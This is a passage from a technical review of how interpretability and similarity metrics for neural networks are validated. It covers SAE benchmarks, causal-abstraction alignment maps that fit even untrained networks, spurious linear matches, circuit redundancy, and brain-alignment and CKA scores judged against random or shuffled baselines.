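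Another test compares snapshots of an SAE taken during its own training. If training improves the SAE, a useful metric should generally rise from early snapshots to late ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied this test to SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE metrics. He trained four SAEs with different designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 snapshots of each.

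Two metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), often moved in the wrong direction. SCR starts with a probe that has learned a misleading association, such as one between a profession and a gender. It removes the latents most closely tied to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP removes the latents tied to one category and checks whether the probe for that category loses more accuracy than the probes for other categories.

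When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell during training. At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs, by roughly 0.10 and 0.05 over the full run. A researcher relying on these scores would have preferred a less trained SAE.

This test assumes that longer training makes an SAE better, but Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data give some reason to doubt this, since better reconstruction need not mean better features. Chanin therefore also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and compared each metric with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. At the metrics' usual settings, TPP had almost no correlation with this match (−0.03), while SCR's correlation was 0.65. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even at the usual setting, an ideal SAE built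 directly from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs had room to represent. A newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric in the audit. It could distinguish the four designs during training, though none of the metrics did so as clearly as reconstruction error.

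Smaller differences were much harder to detect. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements differed between the variants by more than the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other measurements, a different variant scored best with each seed.

In the audit, Chanin scored one fixed SAE on the same layer of Gemma five times, changing only the metric's random seed. From the variation, he estimated that two single scores on one-latent sparse probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the gap to be reliable. The frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE differed by 0.029, so with one run each, the gap could be noise. For the interpretability score, the threshold was 0.016, and the gap of about 0.02 between 0.90 and 0.88 exceeds it. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they come from a different SAE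 and don't account for differences between training runs.

The interpretability score was among the more repeatable metrics, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across the five runs. But it did not reliably separate the Matryoshka variants, and in Heap and colleagues' experiments it did not separate trained language models from random ones. Chanin could not check the score against known features, because his artificial data contain no text for a language model to describe.

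## Causal tests: matching random networks to algorithms and circuits

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can pick up information that the network never uses. Causal tests try to avoid this by changing a network's activations and checking whether its output changes as predicted. An untrained network can pass such a test almost perfectly if the test has a flexible enough fitted part, even though the network can't do the task and so should fail.

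### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Hierarchical equality is a simple task with four items in two pairs. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results, so it has two intermediate variables. To test whether a network works this way, researchers take two inputs, a base and a source, and replace the base's value for one variable with the source's.

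| Run | Left pair | Right pair | Left matches? | Right matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| Source | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | no | yes | no |
| Base with the source's left variable | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no (swapped in) | no | yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap, although the answer to both original inputs is "no". Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

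The swap is easy to make in a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) built by hand in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Two of its units hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero, so both are zero exactly when the left pair matches. They hold 0 and 0 for the base, and 0 and 1 for the source. The swap consists of copying the source's two values into the base run and then running the later layers. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer changes from "no" to "yes".

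Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the metric that criterion M3 concerns, is the share of such swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

### Training an alignment map

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in units of its own. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and others, therefore looks for the variable in a transformed version of the activations. If h is the list of activations in one layer and φ is the alignment map, a swap works as follows:

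z_base = φ(h_base) and z_source = φ(h_source)

z_new = z_base, with the variable's coordinates taken from z_source

h_new = φ⁻¹(z_new)

The network then finishes its computation from h_new. Researchers decide in advance which coordinates of z stand for the variable. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. Researchers then measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

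Because the map is trained on the algorithm's answers, a flexible map can compute part of the algorithm itself. It could compute whether the left pair matches, even if the network never does, and store the result in one coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ could output whatever activations make the later layers give the right answer.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compares three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so a variable has to occupy particular units. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space. The non-linear map is a small neural network with an exact inverse, and adding or widening layers makes it more flexible.

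### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

If φ can be any invertible function, some φ gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
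3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a separate unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* builds φ as a kind of lookup table. The inputs are countable, so only countably many activation vectors can occur in a layer. Each coordinate can take uncountably many real values, so φ can map these vectors so that no two of them share a value in any coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole vector, and therefore the input.

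A swap combines one coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. Together, these coordinates identify both inputs and so determine the algorithm's answer. The combination also differs from every vector that occurs without a swap, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activation vector. The proof uses one from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer.

Assumption 3 guarantees that at least one such vector exists. A small enough change to it leaves the answer the same, so all the vectors in a small region around it are also suitable. The construction can therefore always choose an unused vector, and φ remains invertible. Repeating these steps layer by layer covers algorithms with several variables.

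Unrestricted matching therefore provides no evidence about which algorithm the network uses. Two algorithms that give the same answers would both match the network perfectly, even if they differed at every intermediate step.

The second assumption also holds for untrained transformers. The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with weights drawn independently from a continuous distribution gives different inputs different activations with probability 1. The same property lets probes read information from random layers.

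### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

The proof shows that a map exists, and the experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* test whether training can find one. In the hierarchical equality task, each item was a list of four random numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 units. Trained networks exceeded 99% accuracy.

In these trained networks, linear maps seemed to show where the variables were. IIA for the algorithm with two equality checks was high in the first layers and fell substantially in the third. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared.

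On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80% in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for guessing. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The second task used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Anna and Tom found a coin. Tom gave it to", where the correct next word is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm uses this order to determine the next name. The swaps replaced half of the middle layer's coordinates.

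The models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not, even after full training. Yet with non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100% for untrained models of all four sizes. Training lowered it for the two smallest models, so comparing them with their untrained versions would have shown a gap in the wrong direction. The paper suggests that these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

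The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including those before the model began to learn. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training advanced. Linear maps came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

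Plotting IIA against the flexibility of the map therefore separates trained from untrained models, although IIA under the most flexible maps alone does not. The separation is imperfect, because IIA under linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. This suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

Researchers can also get a low untrained score by stopping the map's training too early. On the untrained 31-million-weight model, the map's error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. Someone who had stopped after 5,000 steps would have recorded a poor match and reported a false gap between the trained and untrained models. For the two smallest models, the map also needed higher numerical precision and a different learning rate to succeed.

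### Does the theorem apply to random networks?

As stated, the theorem does not cover random networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task and they do not. But the proof needs that assumption only for runs without a swap, where the network has to find the right answer on its own. The step that handles swaps works for any network that meets the other four assumptions.

These experiments measured IIA only on runs with swaps, so a network can get a perfect score even if it answers every ordinary question wrongly. Checking ordinary accuracy first would rule out the random networks and the two smallest Pythia models, but it would not help choose between two algorithms for a network that solves the task.

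Another experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests that choice on networks with a known algorithm. The task is to decide whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where A, B and C each state that two items match. This is equivalent to "B and (A or C)", so two algorithms with different intermediate variables give the same answers. For each algorithm, the researchers trained separate networks to store its intermediate variables in the second layer.

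| Algorithm built into the network | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | near 100% | about 75% | near 100% |
| B and (A or C) | near 100% | about 65% | near 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while non-linear maps barely distinguished the two. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than the results from random networks, because the networks here solve the task and their algorithm is known.

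### Existence, learning and new inputs

A lookup table that covers every possible input may exist even if no training procedure can find it. This gap appears with a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first item into its only variable and works out the rest in one step. On the trained network, IIA for this algorithm stayed around 50% even with the non-linear map, although the theorem's construction would give 100%.

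The map fitted more than 99% of its training examples when there were only 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, apparently because it lacked the capacity for so large a table. The network's activations also made fitting harder. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two equality results were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different results, so telling individual first items apart required very fine distinctions.

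New inputs provide a more useful test. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but many of their names had appeared during the map's training. A further experiment with the 410-million-weight model used entirely different names for training and testing:

| Model | Linear map, new names | Non-linear map, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no match found | no match found |
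| Fully trained | fairly high IIA | near 100% |

Changing the names restored a clear gap between the trained and untrained models, even with the non-linear map. A likely reason is that an untrained model gives each name arbitrary activations, so the map has to learn each name separately. The trained model seems to represent the order of the names in a way that carries over to new ones. Probes on untrained networks have a similar weakness with unfamiliar words.

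Holding out names is not a general solution, however. In the hierarchical equality task, every test item was already a new list of random numbers, and random networks still scored above 80% IIA. Whether a test is hard enough depends on what the map could have memorised.

### Linear maps and the way networks store information

Restricting φ to linear maps restores much of the separation, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly. If a trained network stores a variable in another form, a linear map may miss it and give the network a low score. A small gap between trained and untrained networks would then reflect the wrong choice of map.

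Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. But as of their 2025 paper, they knew of no large pretrained language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after the problem of how strictly to limit the map. A strict limit may hide what the network computes, while a loose one allows matches to things the network does not compute. The paper recommends choosing the limit case by case and offers no general rule. It describes trusting the linear maps as intuitive, because their scores follow the model's performance, but acknowledges that it cannot justify this formally.

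### A defence of causal abstraction

These tests are based on causal abstraction, the theory that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. They see the theorem as a stronger version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the definition of "implements" is loose enough.

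Their reply distinguishes how a circuit is implemented from how it can be explained. Suppose a circuit checks whether the left pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four items without checking the right pair. We can still recover the missing result from the left result and the answer, because the right pair matches exactly when those two agree. A suitable transformation of the circuit therefore contains both variables of the original algorithm, although changing one of them means changing several parts of the circuit at once.

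Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the original algorithm. Geiger and colleagues are willing to count it as an implementation, because an experimenter can use the map to work out exactly how to control the circuit. They argue that the doubts are about whether the match explains anything. A good explanation should also predict the system's behavior in untested situations.

They give the example of a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare a pair of arrows. Failing to do so would show that the algorithm described only a narrower skill. They also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variations of a task.

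The experiment with new names supports this reply, since the match to the untrained model broke down when it had to predict something new. But the reply also means that a high IIA on familiar inputs explains little. A researcher who wants to claim more must also report a test on new kinds of input.

Their supporting claim that multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist is too broad. It fits the results for the algorithm that copies the first item, but for the other two hierarchical equality algorithms, such maps scored close to 100% on trained networks.

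### Spurious pathways under linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions does not always prevent false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a map could make a model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to the gender of the subject. English has no such rule, so a competent model would not follow one. But the model's activations do distinguish "the man" from "the woman" along one direction, and changing them along another makes plural verbs more likely. A map can link the two directions even if the model does not use gender to choose the verb.

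Some algebra shows how. If the map is linear and the swap replaces one coordinate, the new activations are

h_new = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)] v

The map reads the difference between the inputs along u and writes it along v. It can be invertible as long as u · v = 1. In a rotation, u and v must point in the same direction.

Let a be the gender direction and b the plural-verb direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Suppose "man" and "woman" differ by 2 along a and not at all along b, and the model switches to a plural verb after a push of 4 along b. A rotation can produce a push of at most 1, half the difference, by using the direction halfway between a and b. A general linear map can read along a + 0.4b and write along 2.5b, which produces a push of 2 × 2.5 = 5, enough to change the verb.

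Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if one direction separates the groups of inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Inputs within each group must also be similar along the separating direction, because the map amplifies small differences within a group too, such as those between two masculine subjects. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

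In their experiments, the map was a rotation followed by a linear function of just two coordinates. On a Pythia model with a billion weights, this map made the subject's gender control the verb much more strongly than a rotation alone did. They call such a match a parasite feature.

The second experiment concerned a more plausible variable, the carry in addition. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it has to carry a one from 7 + 4, so swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced the expected changes.

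To test whether the model used what they had found with the map, they removed the two coordinates from the activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. Carrying is necessary in 45% of sums if all combinations of final digits are equally common, so removing the real carry variable should have lowered accuracy far more. The small drop is strong evidence against the match, but it isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

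They also moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. For the gender and carry variables, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, the two directions could line up.

Earlier researchers disagreed about a related case, in which one direction separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues (2024) called such matches illusions, and Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues argue that their own cases are spurious because the two directions have no causal connection in the model, but they define this independence only informally. Their argument is convincing for gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English.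 For the carry variable, it depends more on the removal test, because carrying and changing the tens digit are related steps in addition.

Their main experiments do not include untrained networks. A gap over an untrained network could show that training produced the two directions, but not that the trained model connects them. A deliberately implausible rule, such as the one linking gender to verb number, is a better control. If a type of map can fit that rule, its success with a plausible rule is weak evidence. CausalGym, a benchmark for causal methods, includes control tasks adapted from probing for a similar purpose.

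### Testing circuits against random ones

Other causal studies look for a circuit, a small subnetwork said to carry out a particular task. A common test leaves the circuit intact and replaces all other activations, for example with their averages. If the network still does the task, the circuit is sufficient. The opposite test disables the circuit to check whether it is necessary, meaning that the network fails without it.

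These tests rest on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for methods that replace activations: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, the replacement does not activate dormant pathways, and the chosen measure of behaviour captures the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they checked had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second check of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about what the full papers contain.

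A sufficiency score also needs a baseline, because almost any circuit will score highly if it contains most of the network. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed hypothesis tests for circuits, including some that compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes their work as the closest existing version of its own test against randomised networks.

Comparing a proposed circuit with random circuits from the same trained network tests whether the choice of parts matters. Testing whether training made the difference requires an untrained network. Random circuits are also easy to beat if the proposed circuit comes from a search. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, and there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of them. A search that keeps the best set it finds should beat most random sets, even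 if no set has a special role. A fairer test would run the same search on networks with random weights and compare the best circuits. Since those networks cannot do the original task, each circuit would have to be scored on how well it reproduces its own network's output.

### Why redundancy allows many explanations

A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of very small networks by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they also found that several algorithms could match one network and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

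Redundancy is a major reason. Suppose that two units each hold a copy of the same yes-or-no input, and the network outputs "yes" if either unit is on. Each unit is sufficient on its own, so there are two equally good circuits. Neither unit is necessary, because disabling just one doesn't change the output. If a task takes ten steps and each step has a spare copy like this, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits that all reproduce the behaviour exactly.

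Random networks are redundant too, because a wide random layer spreads information about its input over all its units. Dropping any 384 of the 768 units in a random projection raises the typical error in squared distances only from about 5% to about 7%. Many halves of the layer therefore preserve nearly the same information, and an analyst could build an explanation on any of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the same behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the explanations are so flexible that several fit the data. Restricting the explanations, for example to linear maps, helps with underspecification. Overdetermination requires more informative interventions.

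In the example with two units, disabling both at once would show that the network depends on the pair. But the number of combinations grows quickly as more units are disabled together. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three. Even testing every set of three would miss a function with four copies, because one copy would always remain.

Comparing the best circuit in a trained network with the best in an untrained one does not solve this problem. If the trained network has 1,024 perfect circuits and the untrained one has none, the comparison distinguishes the two networks but gives no reason to choose one of the 1,024 circuits over the others.

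## Similarity scores: comparing networks with brains and with each other

Researchers sometimes want to know whether a network handles language as a human brain does, or whether two networks have learned to represent the world in the same way. To find out, they show both systems the same sentences or pictures and compute a similarity score from the responses. Such scores can be well above zero for untrained networks, and some are high even for two sets of unrelated random numbers.

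### Predicting brain recordings from activations

The usual way to compare a language model with a brain is regression. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used it. People read or listen to text in a scanner, which records the response of each voxel. Researchers feed the same text to the model and store the activations of one layer. For each voxel, they then look for weights w that predict its responses y from the activations X. Many use ridge regression, which minimises

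‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting when a layer has more activations than there are sentences. The researchers then predict the responses to held-out sentences and compute

brain score = average correlation between predicted and measured responses / noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. The brain score is the average correlation divided by this ceiling, so an average correlation of 0.16 with a ceiling of 0.32 gives a brain score of 0.5. Some studies report the correlation without dividing it by the ceiling.

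The regression is the fitted part of this metric. A network scores well if its activations contain anything that varies with the brain's response and that a linear map can read out. This could be the meaning of the sentence or something as simple as the number of words.

### Comparing geometry directly

Some scores require no fitting and compare which inputs produce similar responses within each system. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers measure how different a system's responses are for every pair of inputs, do this for both systems, and correlate the two lists of differences. If "the dog slept" and "the cat slept" produce similar responses within the brain and within the network, while "prices rose" produces a different response in each, the correlation will be high. The two systems can have different numbers of voxels or activations, because each list has one entry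 per pair of inputs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a similar comparison with dot products. Let X and Y hold the responses of the two systems, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and it can't fall below 0.

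Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input, researchers find the k nearest other inputs in each system and count how many appear in both sets. The score is the average share in common:

overlap = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

### What untrained language models predict

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models with random weights scored well above zero at predicting brain responses. One interpretation was that the transformer architecture might process text in a somewhat brain-like way even before training. The scores could also come from simple properties of the text, because random layers preserve a lot of information about their input.

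Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found evidence for the simpler explanation in fMRI data from people reading short passages. Untrained models explained no variance beyond what sentence length and position explained, and both of these can be computed by counting. On this dataset, the untrained score is therefore not evidence that the architecture is brain-like. A random transformer can easily supply information about length and position if it adds a different embedding at each position in the text.

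The way earlier studies split their data was a bigger problem. fMRI signals change slowly, so consecutive sentences produce similar responses regardless of their meaning. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, many test sentences will have been shown just before or after a training sentence. Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that captured only this similarity over time. With random splits, it predicted the recordings better than the language models did and accounted for most of the variance that the models explained.

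Holding out whole blocks of neighbouring sentences reduces this leak. Sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) still explained most of the trained models' scores with these splits, and word senses and sentence structure added a little more. This suggests that most of what the trained models predicted in these recordings did not require combining words into sentences. Training may still matter, because static embeddings are themselves a product of training.

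*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) also found an effect of training when it compared trained and untrained versions of LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT networks. Training raised the brain scores of all three, and GPT-2 gained more than the LSTM. An untrained architecture's score is therefore a poor guide to its score after training.

The effect was less consistent in *On the Shape of Brainscores for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), which compared the last layers of 36 models with those of their untrained counterparts. The trained version scored higher in 30 of the 36 pairs for one brain region and one story, but in only 22 for the whole left hemisphere and another story. If training made no difference and the pairs were independent, the trained version would score higher in 22 or more pairs about 12% of the time.

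Untrained models can also help check whether larger models are more brain-like. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which models predicted brain activity better as the logarithm of their size increased. They also describe work by Lin and colleagues, who compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture and width and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A wider layer gives the regression more activations to combine, which can raise the score even if the model is untrained. A claim about size therefore needs an untrained baseline for each size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole still favours a link between scale and brain alignment, but Lin and colleagues' result weakens the part of that evidence based on size alone.

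### Recent controls and what they hold fixed

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, changed the transformer so that neighbouring units develop similar responses, as neighbouring patches of cortex do. They compared a trained version's activations with fMRI recordings from five people who had each read 1,000 sentences. They used 80% of the sentences to find pairs of directions, one in the brain data and one in the activations, along which the two vary together, and tested those pairs on the rest.

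They repeated the analysis on an untrained copy of the model, using the same architecture, sentences and fitting method. The trained model matched the brain's language regions significantly better, and regression from its activations also predicted voxel activity better. In a separate control, they compared the trained model with brain regions outside the language network, and the match was again weaker.

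The gap on these sentences is more convincing than one found on passages, because neither model could benefit from sentence length or position within a passage. Every sentence had six words, and the sentences came from large text collections instead of connected passages. However, the recordings were noisy because each person read each sentence only once. A standard transformer also matched the recordings, so the match didn't depend on the new layout of units.

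Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, kept the type of network and the training objective roughly the same and changed the training data. Three control models had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. Parra gave them the same 243 English sentences as the language models and compared all the activations with fMRI recordings from six people. The protein models had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest text model scored 0.23.

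The result shows that not every trained transformer scores well on this test. It is less clear that learning English made the difference, because the control also changes how the text enters the network. Protein models have tokens for amino acids, which are written as single letters, but none for English words, so much of each sentence may have been lost before the first layer. An untrained language model would be a better control for the effect of learning English, since it receives the same tokens as the trained one.

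Parra also removed the positional encodings, which mark word order in a transformer, and brain scores fell by up to 0.4. Parra sees this as evidence that the match depends on sentence structure. But positional encodings also carry sentence length, one of the two features that explained the untrained scores in Feghhi and colleagues' analysis. The models were also trained with positional encodings, so removing them may disrupt much more than word order.

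A model's score can also be compared with how well one person's brain responses predict another's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching about 1,000 short videos. With regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all of the 19 visual regions, even though these models differed widely in architecture and training. Another person's recording is also noisy, which makes it easier to beat. Averaging the recordings of the other nine people gave a much higher reference score.

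Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. A region such as V1, the first visual area of the cortex, matches some regions of another person's brain well and others poorly, and this pattern is similar across people. A model layer that works like V1 should have the same pattern. All the models matched the patterns less closely than brains matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models with the highest overall scores, did poorly on most regions. They conclude that a model can be a good tool for predicting brain responses without being a good model of how the brain computes them. All 47 models were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their scores came from training.

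### Removing the brain from the target

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, October 2026) tested how much a brain-alignment score depends on the brain data. Rahbar fine-tuned Pythia models on 627 sentences with an extra training term, 1 − CKA, that pulled one layer's activations towards the fMRI responses to the same sentences. For the model with 160 million weights, CKA with the fMRI data was 0.095 without this term and 0.337 with it. The fMRI responses of two halves of the participants had a CKA of about 0.54 with each other, so the model trained with the extra term seemed to have reached 62% of what was possible.

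Rahbar then repeated the training with targets that contained no usable information about the brain's response to each sentence. One version paired each sentence with the brain response to a different sentence, and the other replaced the responses with random noise of the same dimension. The model, the text, the order of the data and the strength of the extra term stayed the same. Both versions reached 0.31.

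Across three model sizes, the scrambled targets recovered 83% to 92% of the score. The real brain data added a further 0.028 for the smallest model and 0.068 and 0.064 for the larger ones. These gaps were statistically reliable (p < 0.01 at each size), so the models picked up something specific to the brain. But for the smallest model, the gap was only about 12% of the increase that the extra term produced. The brain-trained models did not do significantly better on a test of English grammar than models trained without the term.

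CKA itself is part of the explanation. The real fMRI target and its shuffled version had a CKA of 0.204 with each other, with no language model involved. Rahbar had reduced the target to 128 dimensions, and 128 divided by the 627 sentences is also 0.204. The match held for other sizes, with 0.051 for 32 dimensions and 0.409 for 256. With n sentences, the responses along one dimension are a list of n numbers, or a direction in n-dimensional space. A target with k dimensions covers k of these n directions. If a second target covers k directions unrelated to the first, an average direction from one has k/n of its squared length inside the other. Researchers can calculate this baseline before they train anything.

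The figure of 0.204 is not a minimum for language models, since the smallest model scored only 0.095 without the extra term. That model's activations probably varied mostly along a few directions, while the fMRI target was spread over 128. If so, training towards any widely spread target would spread out the activations and raise their CKA with other widely spread targets, including the real fMRI target.

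The 83% to 92% figure comes from models trained to raise this particular score, so it can't be applied to the brain scores of ordinary language models. Rahbar also measured CKA on the training sentences and used a single fMRI dataset. The control would work for any similarity score, because researchers only have to break the link between the sentences and the responses and measure again.

### Why unrelated data can look alike

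The same problem affects comparisons between two networks. Linear CKA can also be computed from two tables, one per network, containing the dot products of each input's activations with those of every input, including itself. Suppose the activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each network has d of them per input. The dot product of an input with itself is then about d, while the dot product of two different inputs is typically only about √d in size. When d is large compared with the number of inputs, the diagonals dominate both tables, so the tables look alike even though their off-diagonal entries are unrelated.

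Gröger and colleagues prove that for such data, the expected value of the squared size of the cross-covariance matrix, which is the numerator of CKA, is d²/(n − 1) for n inputs. The same kind of calculation for the denominator gives roughly

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

The baseline for nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, does not depend on network width. If two networks are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in one network are a random choice from the n − 1 other inputs with respect to its neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). The table shows both baselines for 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours.

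| Activations per input | Expected CKA of unrelated data | Expected neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than the layer has units, so their baseline will often be lower than this. More inputs also lower the baseline, and with 100,000, two unrelated layers of width 1,024 would have a CKA of about 0.01. RSA avoids most of the problem because it leaves out each input's comparison with itself, and Gröger and colleagues found that its score on unrelated data stayed near zero.

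Width also inflates CKA when two networks are related. Gröger and colleagues give an example in which two sets of activations share part of their signal and the true CKA is 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider. A study that compares small and large models on the same 1,000 inputs can therefore show similarity growing with model size even if the true similarity is constant.

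### Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Part of their evidence was that better language models arranged captions more similarly to how vision models arranged the matching images.

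In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated this test with a correction for width and depth. They used 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The number of activations per input ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times the number of inputs. Following the original method, they scored each pairing by its most similar pair of layers, which favours deeper models.

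To correct a score, they shuffled the texts so that each image was paired with the wrong one. They used the same shuffle for every layer, recomputed all the layer comparisons and again kept the highest score. Repeating this hundreds of times showed how high the best score could get with no link between images and texts. Widths, depths and the search over layers stayed the same, so the shuffled scores contained the same inflation as the real one. They then set the new zero point at the level that only 5% of shuffled scores would exceed. With 200 shuffles, this took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA on an older graphics card.

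The table shows the correlation between the language model's ability and the similarity between models, before and after the correction. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of activations fits the other after the best possible rotation. The Procrustes figures come from a subset of the vision models.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for self-comparisons | 0.65 | −0.01 |
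| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend weakened a lot in the measures of overall geometry but remained in the neighbour measures. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in how they arrange the inputs overall. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle, Plato's student, wrote about relations between things. They found the same pattern between language and video models, although the neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

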